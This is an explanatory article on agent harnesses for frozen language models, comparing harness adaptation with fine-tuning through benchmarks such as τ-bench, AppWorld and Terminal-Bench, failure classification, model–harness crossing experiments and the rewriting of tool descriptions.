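# Runtime harnesses that adapt a frozen language model to its environment, compared with fine-tuning

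## What a harness does and which parts of it can be changed

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look up a flight, edit a file or refund a customer on its own. It needs a program that picks out the actions in its output, executes them and feeds the results back. Engineers call this program a harness, and they call the model and harness together an agent. In Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, the harness lets a general-purpose model open files, run commands and read the error messages.

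A harness builds the model's input, offers the model tools, executes its actions and decides when a run ends. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), divides this work among six parts: an observation interface, which determines what the model sees of the outside world; a context manager, which selects what goes into each input; a control loop; an action interface; a store for state and files; and a layer for verification and governance. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), defines the harness about as broadly, including the approval gates where a person must agree before the agent continues and the isolation of the machine on which its commands run. A developer can change any of these parts without changing the model.

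The more common way to improve an agent has been to train the model further. *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (Xu, Wen and Li, 2026) instead presents Life-Harness, a system developed at Peking University that changes the harness and keeps the model frozen. A frozen model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. The evidence for each change to the harness comes from recorded runs in which the agent failed.

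### One run from start to finish

τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents from the company Sierra, makes the division of labour easy to see. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated airline and a simulated shop, each with a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer.

In one airline task, a customer named Mia Li wants a one-way economy ticket from New York to Seattle. She has three bags, wants no insurance and would like to pay with two travel certificates. The agent starts the run without any of this information. Its first input contains the environment contract, which here is the airline's policy and a list of tools with their arguments. The customer's opening message follows.

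From then on the model proposes one action at a time, either a message to the customer or a tool call. When it sends a message requesting a user ID, the harness delivers it and returns the answer. The model then calls the tool that looks up a customer's profile, and the harness runs the call against the database and appends the result, including saved payment methods, to the model's input. Next, the model searches for flights with a tool that takes only an origin, a destination and a date, so it has to compare prices and departure times itself. The policy allows only one certificate per reservation. The model must explain this to the customer, whose instructions in that case are to use the larger certificate and put the rest on a credit card. The policy also requires a clear "yes" from the customer before any change to the database. After that the model can call the booking tool, and the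 harness writes the reservation.

The reward is 1 if the final database matches an annotated goal state and the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. An agent that books the wrong flight gets 0, even if the conversation was courteous and plausible. An agent that writes its booking call as ordinary prose also gets 0, because the harness finds no tool call to execute. A run can also use up its step budget. Yao and colleagues allowed 30 agent actions per task, while Xu and colleagues, who reused the benchmark, allowed 200 steps.

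### The loop in symbols

Xu and colleagues put this loop into a notation that also shows where a harness can act. An episode has a task $x$, a contract $C$ and a step budget $B$. Starting the environment $E$ produces a state $s_0$ and a first observation $o_0$. For the airline, the state includes the whole database, and the observation is the customer's first message. After $t$ steps the model's input is the trajectory so far:

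$$\tau_t = (C, x, o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here each $a$ is an action and each $o$ an observation. (The letter τ has nothing to do with the benchmark's name.) The model is a policy $\pi_\theta$, a probability distribution over possible next actions, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. It draws an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a new observation:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = E.\mathrm{STEP}(s_t, a_t)$$

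The harness appends the action and the observation, including any error messages, to the trajectory. The loop repeats until the agent completes the task, the environment ends the episode or the budget runs out. The model's choice depends on the trajectory $\tau_t$, not directly on the environment's state $s_t$. Its information about the airline's database comes only from the results of earlier tool calls, all of which pass through the harness.

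Two kinds of adaptation follow. Let $\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{train}}$ be a collection of recorded runs on training tasks and $H$ the harness. Then a developer can do either of these:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{param}}(\theta, \mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{train}}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad H' \leftarrow \mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{harness}}(H, \mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{train}})$$

The first formula covers every kind of fine-tuning, in which a training procedure takes the old weights and the recordings and returns new weights, while the harness stays the same. In the second, an editing procedure takes the old harness and the recordings and returns a new harness for the same weights. Fine-tuning stores the rule about certificates as small changes to a great many weights, which may also affect how the model behaves in other settings. A harness stores the rule as a sentence in the booking tool's description,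 or as a few lines of code that count the certificates. A person can read the sentence or code, delete it, or attach it to another model.

Xu and colleagues call weight adaptation "model- and task-specific" and harness adaptation environment-specific but "model-agnostic", as long as any new model follows the same interaction protocol. "Model-agnostic" describes some parts of a harness better than others. Code that rejects a payment with a second certificate works the same way whichever model proposed the payment, but a written tip helps only if the model acts on it.

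With $\theta$ fixed, the function $\pi_\theta$ is fixed too, so a harness can change only what goes into it and what happens to the action that comes out. Zhou and colleagues use an example from the psychologist Donald Norman to explain why this can still achieve a good deal. A shopping list replaces a hard problem of recall with an easy one of recognition, without enlarging the shopper's memory.

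### Where the four layers act

Life-Harness adds code at four points in the loop. In the order in which they run:

1. Before the run begins, the contract layer replaces $C$ with a fuller version that spells out the environment's rules and common pitfalls.
2. The skill layer retrieves a short written procedure that fits the task and puts it into the model's initial input.
3. Each time the model has proposed an action, and before the environment receives it, the action layer passes it, repairs it or blocks it with an explanation that the model can read.
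4. Once the feedback has come back, the trajectory layer examines the run so far and the remaining budget, and adds a warning or a correction if progress has stopped.

The contract and skill layers run once per episode, and the other two run at every step. In the published algorithm, even a correctly blocked action uses up one of the $B$ steps.

Xu and colleagues kept the solver (the frozen model that attempts the tasks), the environment, the tasks, the scorer and the step budgets fixed. The editing procedure could rewrite a tool's description but not its native schema, which formally specifies the tool's arguments. The harness also could not carry information from one episode to the next while running. Without such limits, a higher score would be little evidence that the agent had improved, because the editing procedure could raise it by changing the scorer or the budget.

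### Why fixed rules favour a harness

An environment is deterministic if the same action in the same state always has the same result. It is rule-governed if its designers decided in advance which actions are allowed, what form the arguments take and what policies apply. DBBench, a benchmark of database tasks, is a simple example. Its databases run on MySQL, which requires backticks around any column name that contains a space, whatever the table or question. After a few failed runs reveal the problem, a short piece of code can add the backticks in all later runs, so no model has to learn the rule. Such a fix may not exist when success depends on taste or on facts specific to one case.

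τ-bench's database operations are deterministic, but its simulated customer is a language model, which can phrase the same request differently or get its own instructions wrong. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the simulated customer had an error rate of 40 percent in the retail domain, with critical errors at 12 percent. In the paper's own telecom domain, where the customer's behaviour is tied to the state of a simulated phone, the figures were 16 and 6 percent. Some failed runs are therefore caused by the simulated customer, and no harness around the agent will prevent them.

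### How the idea developed

The loop is the oldest part of a harness. In ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, a model writes a thought, takes an action and reads the result before thinking again. In 2023 Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, stored programs that had worked in a library and reused them, with no change to the model's weights. In 2024 the developers of SWE-agent redesigned the commands through which a fixed model reads and edits code, and the model's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose substantially. Guo and colleagues regard this as the first empirical demonstration that interface design matters. They credit the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto and OpenAI with establishing the term "harness engineering", which spread in 2026. *Terminus-2*, the official agent of the benchmark Terminal-Bench, still uses a ReAct-style loop to send keystrokes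 to a terminal, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026).

### The benchmarks and their scores

Xu and colleagues tested Life-Harness in eight environments. The held-out tasks are those that played no part in building the harness.

| Environment | What the agent has to do | Held-out tasks | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Do chores in a house described in text, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it in its place | 109 | 50 |
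| WebShop | Search a simulated online shop and buy the item that fits a description, including options and price | 200 | 20 |
| OS | Answer questions about a computer's files and processes, or change them, with shell commands | 144 | 16 |
| DBBench | Answer questions about a database, or change it, in the query language SQL | 300 | 15 |
| τ-bench, airline | Book, change and cancel flights for a simulated customer under a written policy | 20 | 200 |
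| τ-bench, retail | Handle orders, returns and exchanges in the same way | 40 | 200 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | Help a simulated customer to repair a phone service | 40 | 200 |
| AppWorld | Complete tasks that span several applications through their programming interfaces | 57 | 50 |

The customer-service sets are small. One airline task is worth five percentage points, so modest differences there warrant caution. Scores from different years may also not be comparable, because *SEATauBench* (2026) used corrected versions of the airline and retail domains.

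In τ²-bench's telecom domain, both the agent and the customer have tools. The agent can switch on roaming for the account, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode on the phone, so the agent has to ask them to do it. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks by combining small faults and kept a balanced selection of 114. Code checks the final state, for example whether the phone has service. The models they tested in 2025 scored around 20 percentage points lower when they had to guide a customer than when they operated every tool themselves.

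Terminal-Bench, which other harness studies use, is less uniform. The agent receives a task description and a command line inside a container, a sealed-off virtual workspace, and a set of tests decides whether it has succeeded. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0, which has 89 tasks, each with its own environment. A rule discovered in one task may therefore be useless in the next, and a harness has less fixed structure to exploit than in an airline with a single policy. The version matters here too, because tasks have been repaired and removed. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, in some of which the instructions had not matched the tests. For version 4.0, the maintainers removed eight tasks and fixed 19 more. The leaderboard for version 2.1 lists the model and the agent program in separate columns, but each score is for the two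 together. Its top entry in September 2026 was GPT-6 Astra running in Codex CLI, at 87.4 percent.

Most of these results are pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. To estimate it on Terminal-Bench, *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) averages five runs per task and counts a run that crashed for infrastructure reasons as a failure. Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all of $k$ attempts at a task succeed. It differs from the older pass@k, the probability that at least one of them does. If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimates for that task are

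$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in three runs out of four. Its pass@1 is 75 percent, its pass@3 is 100 percent and its pass^3 is only 25 percent. For an airline that serves thousands of customers with the same request, pass^3 is the more telling number. Xu and colleagues ran each customer-service task three times and report both pass@1 and pass^3. They ran ALFWorld, WebShop, OS and DBBench tasks once each, so for those four environments there is no measure of how reliably the agent repeats a success.

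## Finding out whether the interface or the model is at fault

A success rate shows what share of runs failed, but not why. Two agents can both score 40 percent on DBBench, one because it writes invalid SQL and the other because it writes valid SQL that retrieves the wrong data, and the same fix will not help both. Xu and colleagues suspected that the interface was at fault when a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, solved 74.0 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems but only 43.1 percent of the household tasks in ALFWorld. The failed runs are better evidence than this comparison, which is only suggestive because skill at mathematics need not carry over to household tasks.

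### Four classes of failure

Before designing Life-Harness, Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on training tasks and had a language model read the complete record of every failed run. It gave each run one primary class according to fixed rules, and human reviewers checked all the labels. The annotator works through the classes in this order and stops at the first that fits:

1. Action not executable. The model writes a tool call, a command or its final answer as ordinary text when it should have used a tool. Or it does call a tool, but with an unknown name, broken formatting, a missing argument or an argument of the wrong type. SQL that the database cannot parse also belongs here.
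2. Contract misunderstood. The call executes, but the model has chosen the wrong tool for a critical step, submitted too early or skipped a required step. An argument can also have the right type and the wrong content, such as a sentence of explanation where DBBench expects an exact value.
3. Run degenerates. The individual actions are valid, but the agent repeats itself until the budget runs out, keeps going after many replies of "Nothing happens", or commits early to a bad strategy, such as buying the first item it finds without comparing others.
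4. Residual reasoning error. None of the above applies. The agent largely followed the protocol and got a calculation, a query or a choice wrong.

All four classes occurred, and the most common one varied by environment. It also varies by model. In *Trace-to-Architecture*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B often failed in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, because the environment could not parse its actions. The stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made few such errors and lost more of its points through wrong procedures and wrong answers. A diagnosis made with one model may therefore not apply to another.

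### One failed run, classified

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, describe an AppWorld run in which the agent had to request money through the payment app Venmo. The decisive steps were these:

1. The agent read the documentation of the function for payment requests, which lists an email address among the required fields.
2. It sent a request with an amount of 54 and the description "Amazon Purchases", but no email address.
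3. The call failed, but the program swallowed the error. The next step reported success, although no payment request existed.
4. The harness took the reported success as progress and let the agent declare the task complete.

Under the rules of Xu and colleagues, the run counts as "action not executable" because an argument is missing in step 2. The annotator stops there, but the run also meets another test. The agent submitted too early, which the rules treat as a sign of a misunderstood contract. It did not repeat itself, so the run did not degenerate. A reader could also reasonably blame the model for omitting the required field, since it had just read the documentation that included it. The run therefore fits at least two classes and arguably three, and the order of the tests determines which one it gets.

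### Why the interface share is an upper bound

Xu and colleagues chose this order so that later symptoms would not hide earlier interface failures. If an agent writes its tool call as prose, the call never runs, and the agent eventually exhausts its budget, the useful label is the unexecuted call. This order makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it is less good for estimating how many failures the interface causes by itself, because a run with both a malformed call and a wrong calculation counts entirely as an interface failure. The combined share of the first three classes is best read as an upper bound on the share of failures that a better interface alone would turn into successes.

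Wang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how loose the bound can be. With the initial harness, 384 AppWorld test tasks failed because Qwen3.5-9B had trouble producing or executing calls to the applications. With the revised harness, the model solved 216 of these tasks. Another 150 still failed, but because the calls had the wrong content, such as a change to the wrong object, and only 18 failed because of the original problem. So revising the harness exposed a second failure in 39 percent of the 384 tasks. Even the 216 may overstate how many failures were due to the interface alone, since the final harness contained other improvements too, and each harness ran only once.

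Removing an interface error can lower the score. When Wang and colleagues put Qwen3.5-9B into a ReAct loop in ScienceWorld, the share of runs with formatting errors fell from 13 to 3 percent, but the share with a fatal mistake, which costs the agent 100 points, rose from 29 to 62 percent. Fewer formatting errors let the agent get further, and in most of the additional failures it made progress earlier than before and then took a fatal action.

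The bound applies to the causes of failures, not to everything a harness can repair. Life-Harness has contract, action and trajectory layers to match the first three classes, but no class matches its skill layer, whose written procedures may well prevent some of the errors in the residual class. Conversely, buying the first item without comparing it with others counts as degeneration, even though a more careful model would not need a harness to stop it.

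### Crossing models with harnesses

These labels depend on someone's reading of a transcript. An experiment can test them more directly by running the same tasks with the same model in another harness, and with another model in the same harness. In October 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did this on a large scale in *When Agents Fail*, crossing four harnesses (DeepAgents, OpenCode, Pi CLI and Codex CLI) with four core models (DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B).

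The six benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2, SWE-bench-45 (45 software problems that should take an experienced developer at least an hour), VitaBench (conversations with simulated customers), LOCA-Bench (plans that require tracking very long inputs), ClawMark (office work spread over several days) and AgentSkillOS (choosing suitable skills and producing files). Each pairing attempted each task four times. DeepSeek's model cannot process images, so the study left it out of the last two benchmarks. The study also included a harder version of AgentSkillOS and two fixed reference pairs, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own harness. In total, it covers 111 settings and 52,168 trajectories. Tool permissions, budgets and stopping conditions were the same across harnesses, but each harness kept its own prompts and control loop.

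Zhang and colleagues separate solving a task from finishing a run properly. For task $i$ and attempt $r$, let $U_{i,r}$ be 1 if the run ended normally and left something the evaluator could grade, and 0 otherwise. The valid completion rate (VCR) is the average over all tasks $\mathcal{T}$ and $R$ attempts:

$$\mathrm{VCR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|R}\sum_{i}\sum_{r} U_{i,r}$$

Whether a completion is valid doesn't depend on whether it is correct. On SWE-bench-45, a patch that applies cleanly counts as a valid completion even if it fixes nothing. There were also 25 runs that solved the problem but didn't count as valid completions because they then crashed.

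Model–harness fit combines the two. Let $S_{i,r}$ be the task score between 0 and 1, and let $J_{m,h,b}$ be the average of $U_{i,r}S_{i,r}$ for model $m$, harness $h$ and benchmark $b$, so that only valid completions earn credit. Fit compares this with the best result that the same model achieved in any of the harnesses, averaged over the benchmarks $\mathcal{B}$:

$$F_{m,h} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{b} \frac{J_{m,h,b}}{\max_{h'} J_{m,h',b}}$$

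A fit of 80 percent means that a model in that harness performs, on average, 80 percent as well as it does in its best harness. A higher fit does not mean a better model. Qwen in Codex CLI had the highest fit of any pairing, 91 percent, but MiniMax solved more than twice as many software problems as Qwen when each used its best harness.

### Computing an interaction residual

The interaction residual measures how far a particular pairing departs from what the averages of its model and its harness would predict. If $v_{m,h}$ is the valid completion rate of a pairing and a dot stands for an average over models or harnesses, then

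$$\Delta_{m,h} = v_{m,h} - v_{m,\cdot} - v_{\cdot,h} + v_{\cdot,\cdot}$$

Two models and two harnesses are enough for an example. These are their valid completion rates on SWE-bench-45, in percent:

| | Pi CLI | Codex CLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | 96.1 | 39.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.2 | 98.3 | 95.3 |
| Average | 94.2 | 68.9 | 81.5 |

Kimi is 13.7 points below the overall average, and Codex CLI is 12.6 points below it. If the two deficits simply added up, Kimi in Codex CLI would finish about 55.1 percent of its runs properly. It actually finishes 39.4 percent, so the residual is −15.7 points, a further shortfall specific to this combination of model and harness.

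In a two-by-two table all four residuals have the same size, so Qwen in Pi CLI also gets −15.7, even though it finished 92.2 percent of its runs properly. A negative residual therefore suggests a bad pairing only if the rate itself is also low. The size of a residual also depends on which models and harnesses are compared. With all four models and harnesses in the table, the residual for Kimi in Codex CLI is −19.7.

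### Rankings that change with the model

The average success rates on SWE-bench-45, again in percent, show why testing in a single harness can mislead:

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

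A developer who tested only in Codex CLI would prefer DeepSeek's model to MiniMax's, but in OpenCode, MiniMax's solves almost twice as many problems. Kimi and MiniMax can clearly do better than their low scores in Codex CLI. DeepSeek's model, by contrast, finished at least 94 percent of its runs properly in every harness but never solved much more than a third of the problems. This suggests that the fault lies with the model, or possibly with a weakness that all four harnesses share.

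No harness was best everywhere. On LOCA-Bench, every model did best with Codex CLI, and MiniMax scored 87 percent with it but at most 24 percent with any other harness. On that benchmark, the harness accounted for 67 percent of the variation between average scores and the model for 9 percent, with the rest due to particular pairings of harness and model. Averaged over the six benchmarks and the three models that ran on all of them, OpenCode had the best fit, and it stayed first when Zhang and colleagues left out any one model or benchmark. The order of the other harnesses was less stable. Without Kimi, for example, Codex CLI overtook Pi CLI.

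The oddest result is Kimi's on ClawMark. It scored 12 out of 100 in Codex CLI, where it finished every run properly, and 70 in OpenCode, where it finished only 88 percent properly. Anyone who saw only the Codex CLI result would probably blame the model for the poor score, since every run had finished properly.

Zhang and colleagues looked for responses in which Kimi announced an action in its reasoning but produced neither an action nor any text. These occurred in 40.5 percent of runs in Pi CLI, 6.75 percent in Codex CLI and none in the other two harnesses. Kimi scored only 12 in Pi CLI, but these responses don't seem to explain the low score, because within each harness the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the rest. The cause is still unknown. Kimi used about 60,000 tokens per run in Pi CLI and 170,000 in Codex CLI, against 3.2 million in OpenCode, so most of the low-scoring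 runs probably stopped long before the work was done.

### Tracing the fault to a component

A crossed experiment cannot identify which part of a harness to repair, because swapping the whole harness changes its prompts, tools and control loop at once. Chen and colleagues built HarnessFix to find that part. It converts each run into a list of steps with their requests, responses and external effects. Data-flow links record which earlier information a step used, and control-flow links record why the harness moved from one step to the next. Each step also points to the prompt, tool description or lines of code that produced it.

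HarnessFix works backwards from the visible failure. In the payment run, it starts with the premature declaration of completion and traces it to the reported success, the suppressed error and the missing email address. It assesses which of these steps contributed to the failure and attributes them to parts of the harness, in this case the completion rule and the missing error report. The repair makes errors visible and requires evidence of a payment request before the agent can finish. HarnessFix merges similar diagnoses from different runs before it edits anything, because a single failure may be an accident.

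To test the diagnoses, three annotators labelled 20 failed runs from each of four benchmarks. The language model that makes the diagnosis found the responsible step in 55 percent of cases from the raw record and in 85 percent with the full set of links and pointers. The repairs also worked better with the diagnosis. On AppWorld, with GPT-5 mini as the solver, they raised the success rate from 36.7 to 43.0 percent, but only to 38.1 percent when HarnessFix worked from plain summaries of the runs. However, the annotators labelled only failures of the harness, and every diagnosis names at least one part of the harness. HarnessFix therefore provides good evidence about where in a harness a fault lies, but hardly any about whether the harness or the model is at fault.

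Trace-to-Architecture is more cautious about assigning a cause. A language model proposes a cause, states the conditions under which it should apply, and checks it against both successful and failed runs. If the record does not settle the question, the case stays unresolved until there is better logging or a targeted experiment. For written guidance, the record should show whether the guidance did not exist, the harness did not retrieve it, it was retrieved but did not reach the model's input, or the model received it and did not follow it.

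One ALFWorld task required a mug, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash picked up and cooled a cup, even though its input included an instruction to match the exact type of object. In nine of 13 failed runs, the model likewise received guidance and did not follow it, so rewriting the text was unlikely to help. The editing model turned the rule into code that rejects the wrong object. At first, this code also blocked lamps that the agent needed as tools, and a corrected version still broke some tasks that the agent had previously solved. After further checks were added, Wang and colleagues switched the checks and a new set of written tips on and off separately on 32 training tasks. The checks alone raised the number of solved tasks from 21 to 31, and the tips added nothing. The model was at fault here because it did not follow an instruction, but a change to the harness fixed the failure.

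Before each test, Trace-to-Architecture also requires a written prediction of which tasks should improve, which must not get worse, and how to tell from the record that the change took effect. Wang and colleagues gave these diagnostic and testing instructions to Meta-Harness, an existing system that rewrites harness code, and its average ScienceWorld score rose by 21.6 points. Each of the three development runs with the new instructions beat all three with the old ones. The weakness is that the same language model writes the predictions and judges whether they came true.

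### A diagnostic procedure

Together, these methods suggest an order of work for someone with a pile of failed runs:

1. Set aside the runs that failed because of a crashed server, a faulty test or an error by the simulated customer.
2. Check whether each remaining run ended normally and left a gradable result. If many did not, look at timeouts, error handling and the final submission before judging the model's reasoning.
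3. Compare what the model wrote with what the environment received, and look for swallowed errors. A clean ending does not make this step unnecessary, as Kimi's runs on ClawMark show.
4. At the step where the run went wrong, check whether the model's input contained the rule or fact it needed. If not, the harness failed to supply it. If so, the model failed to use it, though a check in code may still help.
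5. Repair the earliest interface fault and run the same tasks again. Classify the failures that remain from scratch.
6. Run a sample of the tasks with a second model and a second harness, several times each.

The last step has four typical outcomes:

| Result on the same tasks | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| Both models do badly in one harness and well in the other | The first harness |
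| One model does badly in one harness only, and the other does well in both | That particular pairing |
| One model completes its runs properly in both harnesses but gets the tasks wrong, and the other solves them | The model |
| Both models fail in both harnesses | The task or its tests, or an ability that both models lack |

The third row is the strongest sign of a fault in the model, especially if the failed runs contain every fact the model needed and no rejected actions. Even then, the failure may be a recoverable execution defect, which is a mistake that the model could already have avoided and that a rule stated in advance would prevent. Repeated attempts scored by pass@k help distinguish such a defect from a lack of capability.

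## Stating the environment's rules before the run

If a model breaks a rule that was missing from its input, the simplest repair is to add the rule. That is the contract layer's job. Xu and colleagues write the operation as

$$C' = C \oplus \Delta_C$$

where $\Delta_C$ is a short set of additions to the original contract $C$.

### Before and after

τ-bench's simulated shop has a tool that cancels a pending order. Suppose a customer has ordered a lamp and a kettle and no longer wants the lamp. An agent that knows only that the tool cancels orders may call it and lose the kettle too. Life-Harness adds two facts to the description: the tool cancels the whole order, and it accepts only two reasons. The agent can then explain the options to the customer before it changes anything.

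The table shows this addition and three others. The right-hand column's content comes from Life-Harness, but the wording of both columns is illustrative.

| Tool | Minimal description | Description with additions |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a pending order | Cancels a pending order. | Cancels the whole order. The reason must be "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". |
| Change items in a pending order | Replaces items in a pending order. | Works only once per order. Each new item must be a different, available version of the same product. |
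| Return delivered items | Returns items from a delivered order. | Allows one return or exchange per order. Customers can return an item even if the shop no longer has it in stock. |
| Enable roaming (telecom) | Turns on roaming for a line. | Turns on roaming for the account only. The customer must switch on Data Roaming on the phone. |

The shop's product records have an availability field that matters only for new purchases. A model could easily conclude from this field that an unavailable item cannot be returned, and the addition about returns corrects that inference.

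A tool description is the same for every task, but some facts, such as the table and column names in DBBench, differ between tasks. DBBench cleans up these names, cuts them off at 64 characters and adds a suffix if two would otherwise be the same. Code in the contract layer repeats these steps for the current table and puts the exact names into the model's input as what Xu and colleagues call a schema card. The agent could have looked up the same names with a query, so the card saves it some of its 15 steps without giving away an answer.

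### Where the additions come from

The most obvious source of the environment's rules is written policy. The airline's policy allows cancellation under four conditions, and Life-Harness repeats them in the description of the cancellation tool.

Other rules aren't written in any policy, so someone has to find them by using the tool. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, ran each tool on at least one task that should work and one that should return an error or nothing. When they requested a single day's prices from a stock-price tool, it returned nothing because it needs a start date and a later end date. A developer reading only the argument list would miss this limitation, so it is worth stating.

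Repeated failures are the third source. When Anthropic launched web search for its model Claude, the model kept adding "2025" to its searches, which biased the results. The company corrected this by editing the tool's description, according to Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*. Such a pattern shows that the contract is missing something, but any addition must still agree with the policy and with how the tool behaves.

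### What rewriting achieves

Xu and colleagues measured the contract layer's contribution by removing it from the finished harness and keeping the other three layers. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the solver, accuracy on DBBench fell from 65 to about 54 percent, a relative drop of 16.9 percent. The relative drop was 17.5 percent in retail, 16.0 in telecom, 14.1 in OS and 8.3 in airline (a difference of three runs out of 60), but only 4.4 in WebShop and 1.0 in ALFWorld. These figures probably understate what the written rules can do alone, because the action layer checks many of the same rules in code.

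Other experiments change only the tool descriptions. Hasan and colleagues first examined 856 tools from 103 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Three language models scored each description, and 97.1 percent of the descriptions had at least one defect. About 90 percent did not adequately state the tool's limitations, and 56 percent did not make its purpose clear.

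Hasan and colleagues then had a language model expand the descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six domains, including finance, navigation and web search. The expanded versions covered purpose, guidelines, limitations, parameters and examples. Averaged over the tasks, the results were as follows:

| Model | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
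| GPT-4.1 | 18.2 | 29.4 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9 | 26.0 | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7 | 25.3 | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6 | 21.2 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points, and the median number of steps rose by 67 percent. Of the 24 combinations of model and domain, 13 improved and 4 got worse.

The increase in steps may come from the longer descriptions, from differences between two studies, or from both. For the first three models, the "before" figures come from an earlier study, and Hasan and colleagues also replaced that study's search tool. They ran both versions themselves only for Qwen3-Next, and its number of steps fell by about a quarter. However, that model also received shorter descriptions, without the parameter explanations and examples, because its context window was smaller.

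In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 kinds of information about tools, such as parameter types, usage examples and constraints on when to call a tool. They added or removed these one at a time in WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks. With GPT-4o as the solver, adding constraints raised the success rate by between 0.75 and 11.25 points in all three domains for which the paper gives results. Only two of the 14 tool collections they surveyed stated such constraints. Most other changes helped in one domain and hurt in another. For example, marking which parameters are required raised success by 2.5 points in data analysis and lowered it by 5.6 points in email.

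The effects also depended on the model. Twelve of the 17 kinds of information changed success in different directions for GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the labels on optional parameters lowered the success rates of GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised Haiku's by 7.5 points. A contract written for one solver may therefore not suit others, even in the same environment.

The largest test of unfamiliar tools comes from Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*. They trained a small model to write tool descriptions for GPT-4.1, whose weights stayed frozen, and tested it on 4,585 tools that the small model had not seen. On requests that needed several tools, the success rate was 33.5 percent with the original descriptions, 41.5 percent after a language model rewrote them according to general guidelines, and 44.6 percent with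 the trained model's descriptions. On simpler requests, the figures were 59.2, 61.6 and 60.7 percent. The harness called the correct tool at every step, whatever GPT-4.1 had chosen, so that one mistake could not affect the next step. The scores are therefore probably higher than the same agent would reach unaided.

Stronger models gained less on a different benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The trained writer's descriptions raised the score of Gemini 3 Pro Preview by at most 1.4 points, to 86.4 percent.

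### Where to put a rule, and how much to write

A rule can go into the description of one tool or into the system prompt, the general instructions at the start of the model's input. *JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts conventions that many tools share, such as date formats, into the system prompt once, and each tool's description contains a short pointer to them. Exceptions and differences between similar tools stay in the individual tool's description. In the paper's example, two tools both return lists of countries, and a sentence added to each description reserves one for questions about investing and the other for everything else.

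The JTPRO paper tests revisions to general instructions and tool descriptions on a synthetic collection of 124 business tools and 404 requests, counting a call as correct if the tool and all its arguments were right. With one training example per tool, GPT-4o mini got 44.8 percent of calls right at first, 50.2 percent after the prompt optimiser GEPA had revised the general instructions, and 60.2 percent after JTPRO had revised the tool descriptions too. For GPT-5 the figures were 68.8, 80.2 and 84.7 percent. Most of GPT-5's gain therefore came from revising the general instructions, while most of GPT-4o mini's came from revising the tool descriptions. The tests didn't run any of the tools, so they don't show how many more tasks the agents would have completed.

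Examples seem to matter less than rules. Hasan and colleagues found no statistically significant loss in any combination of model and domain when they left examples out, and Lu and colleagues found no consistent effect of examples across domains. One short phrase in a tool's description can be enough. Guo, Dong and colleagues describe a tool that looks up the year in which a scientific work appeared. When asked about Newton's law of gravitation, the agent searched for "Law of Universal Gravitation" and failed. Once the description required the full title, the agent searched for *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. An example may still be the clearest way to show a complicated format, and Anthropic suggests adding better ones if a tool receives many invalid arguments.

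The harness sends the contract to the model with every request, so extra text adds cost and delay each time. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) notes this effect in a prototype whose system prompt grew from 13 to 33 lines by trial and error. Long inputs can also distract the model. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* explains that Claude Code's developers considered putting instructions for using the product into its system prompt. But users seldom asked about this, and the developers decided that the text would cause "context rot" and interfere with writing code.

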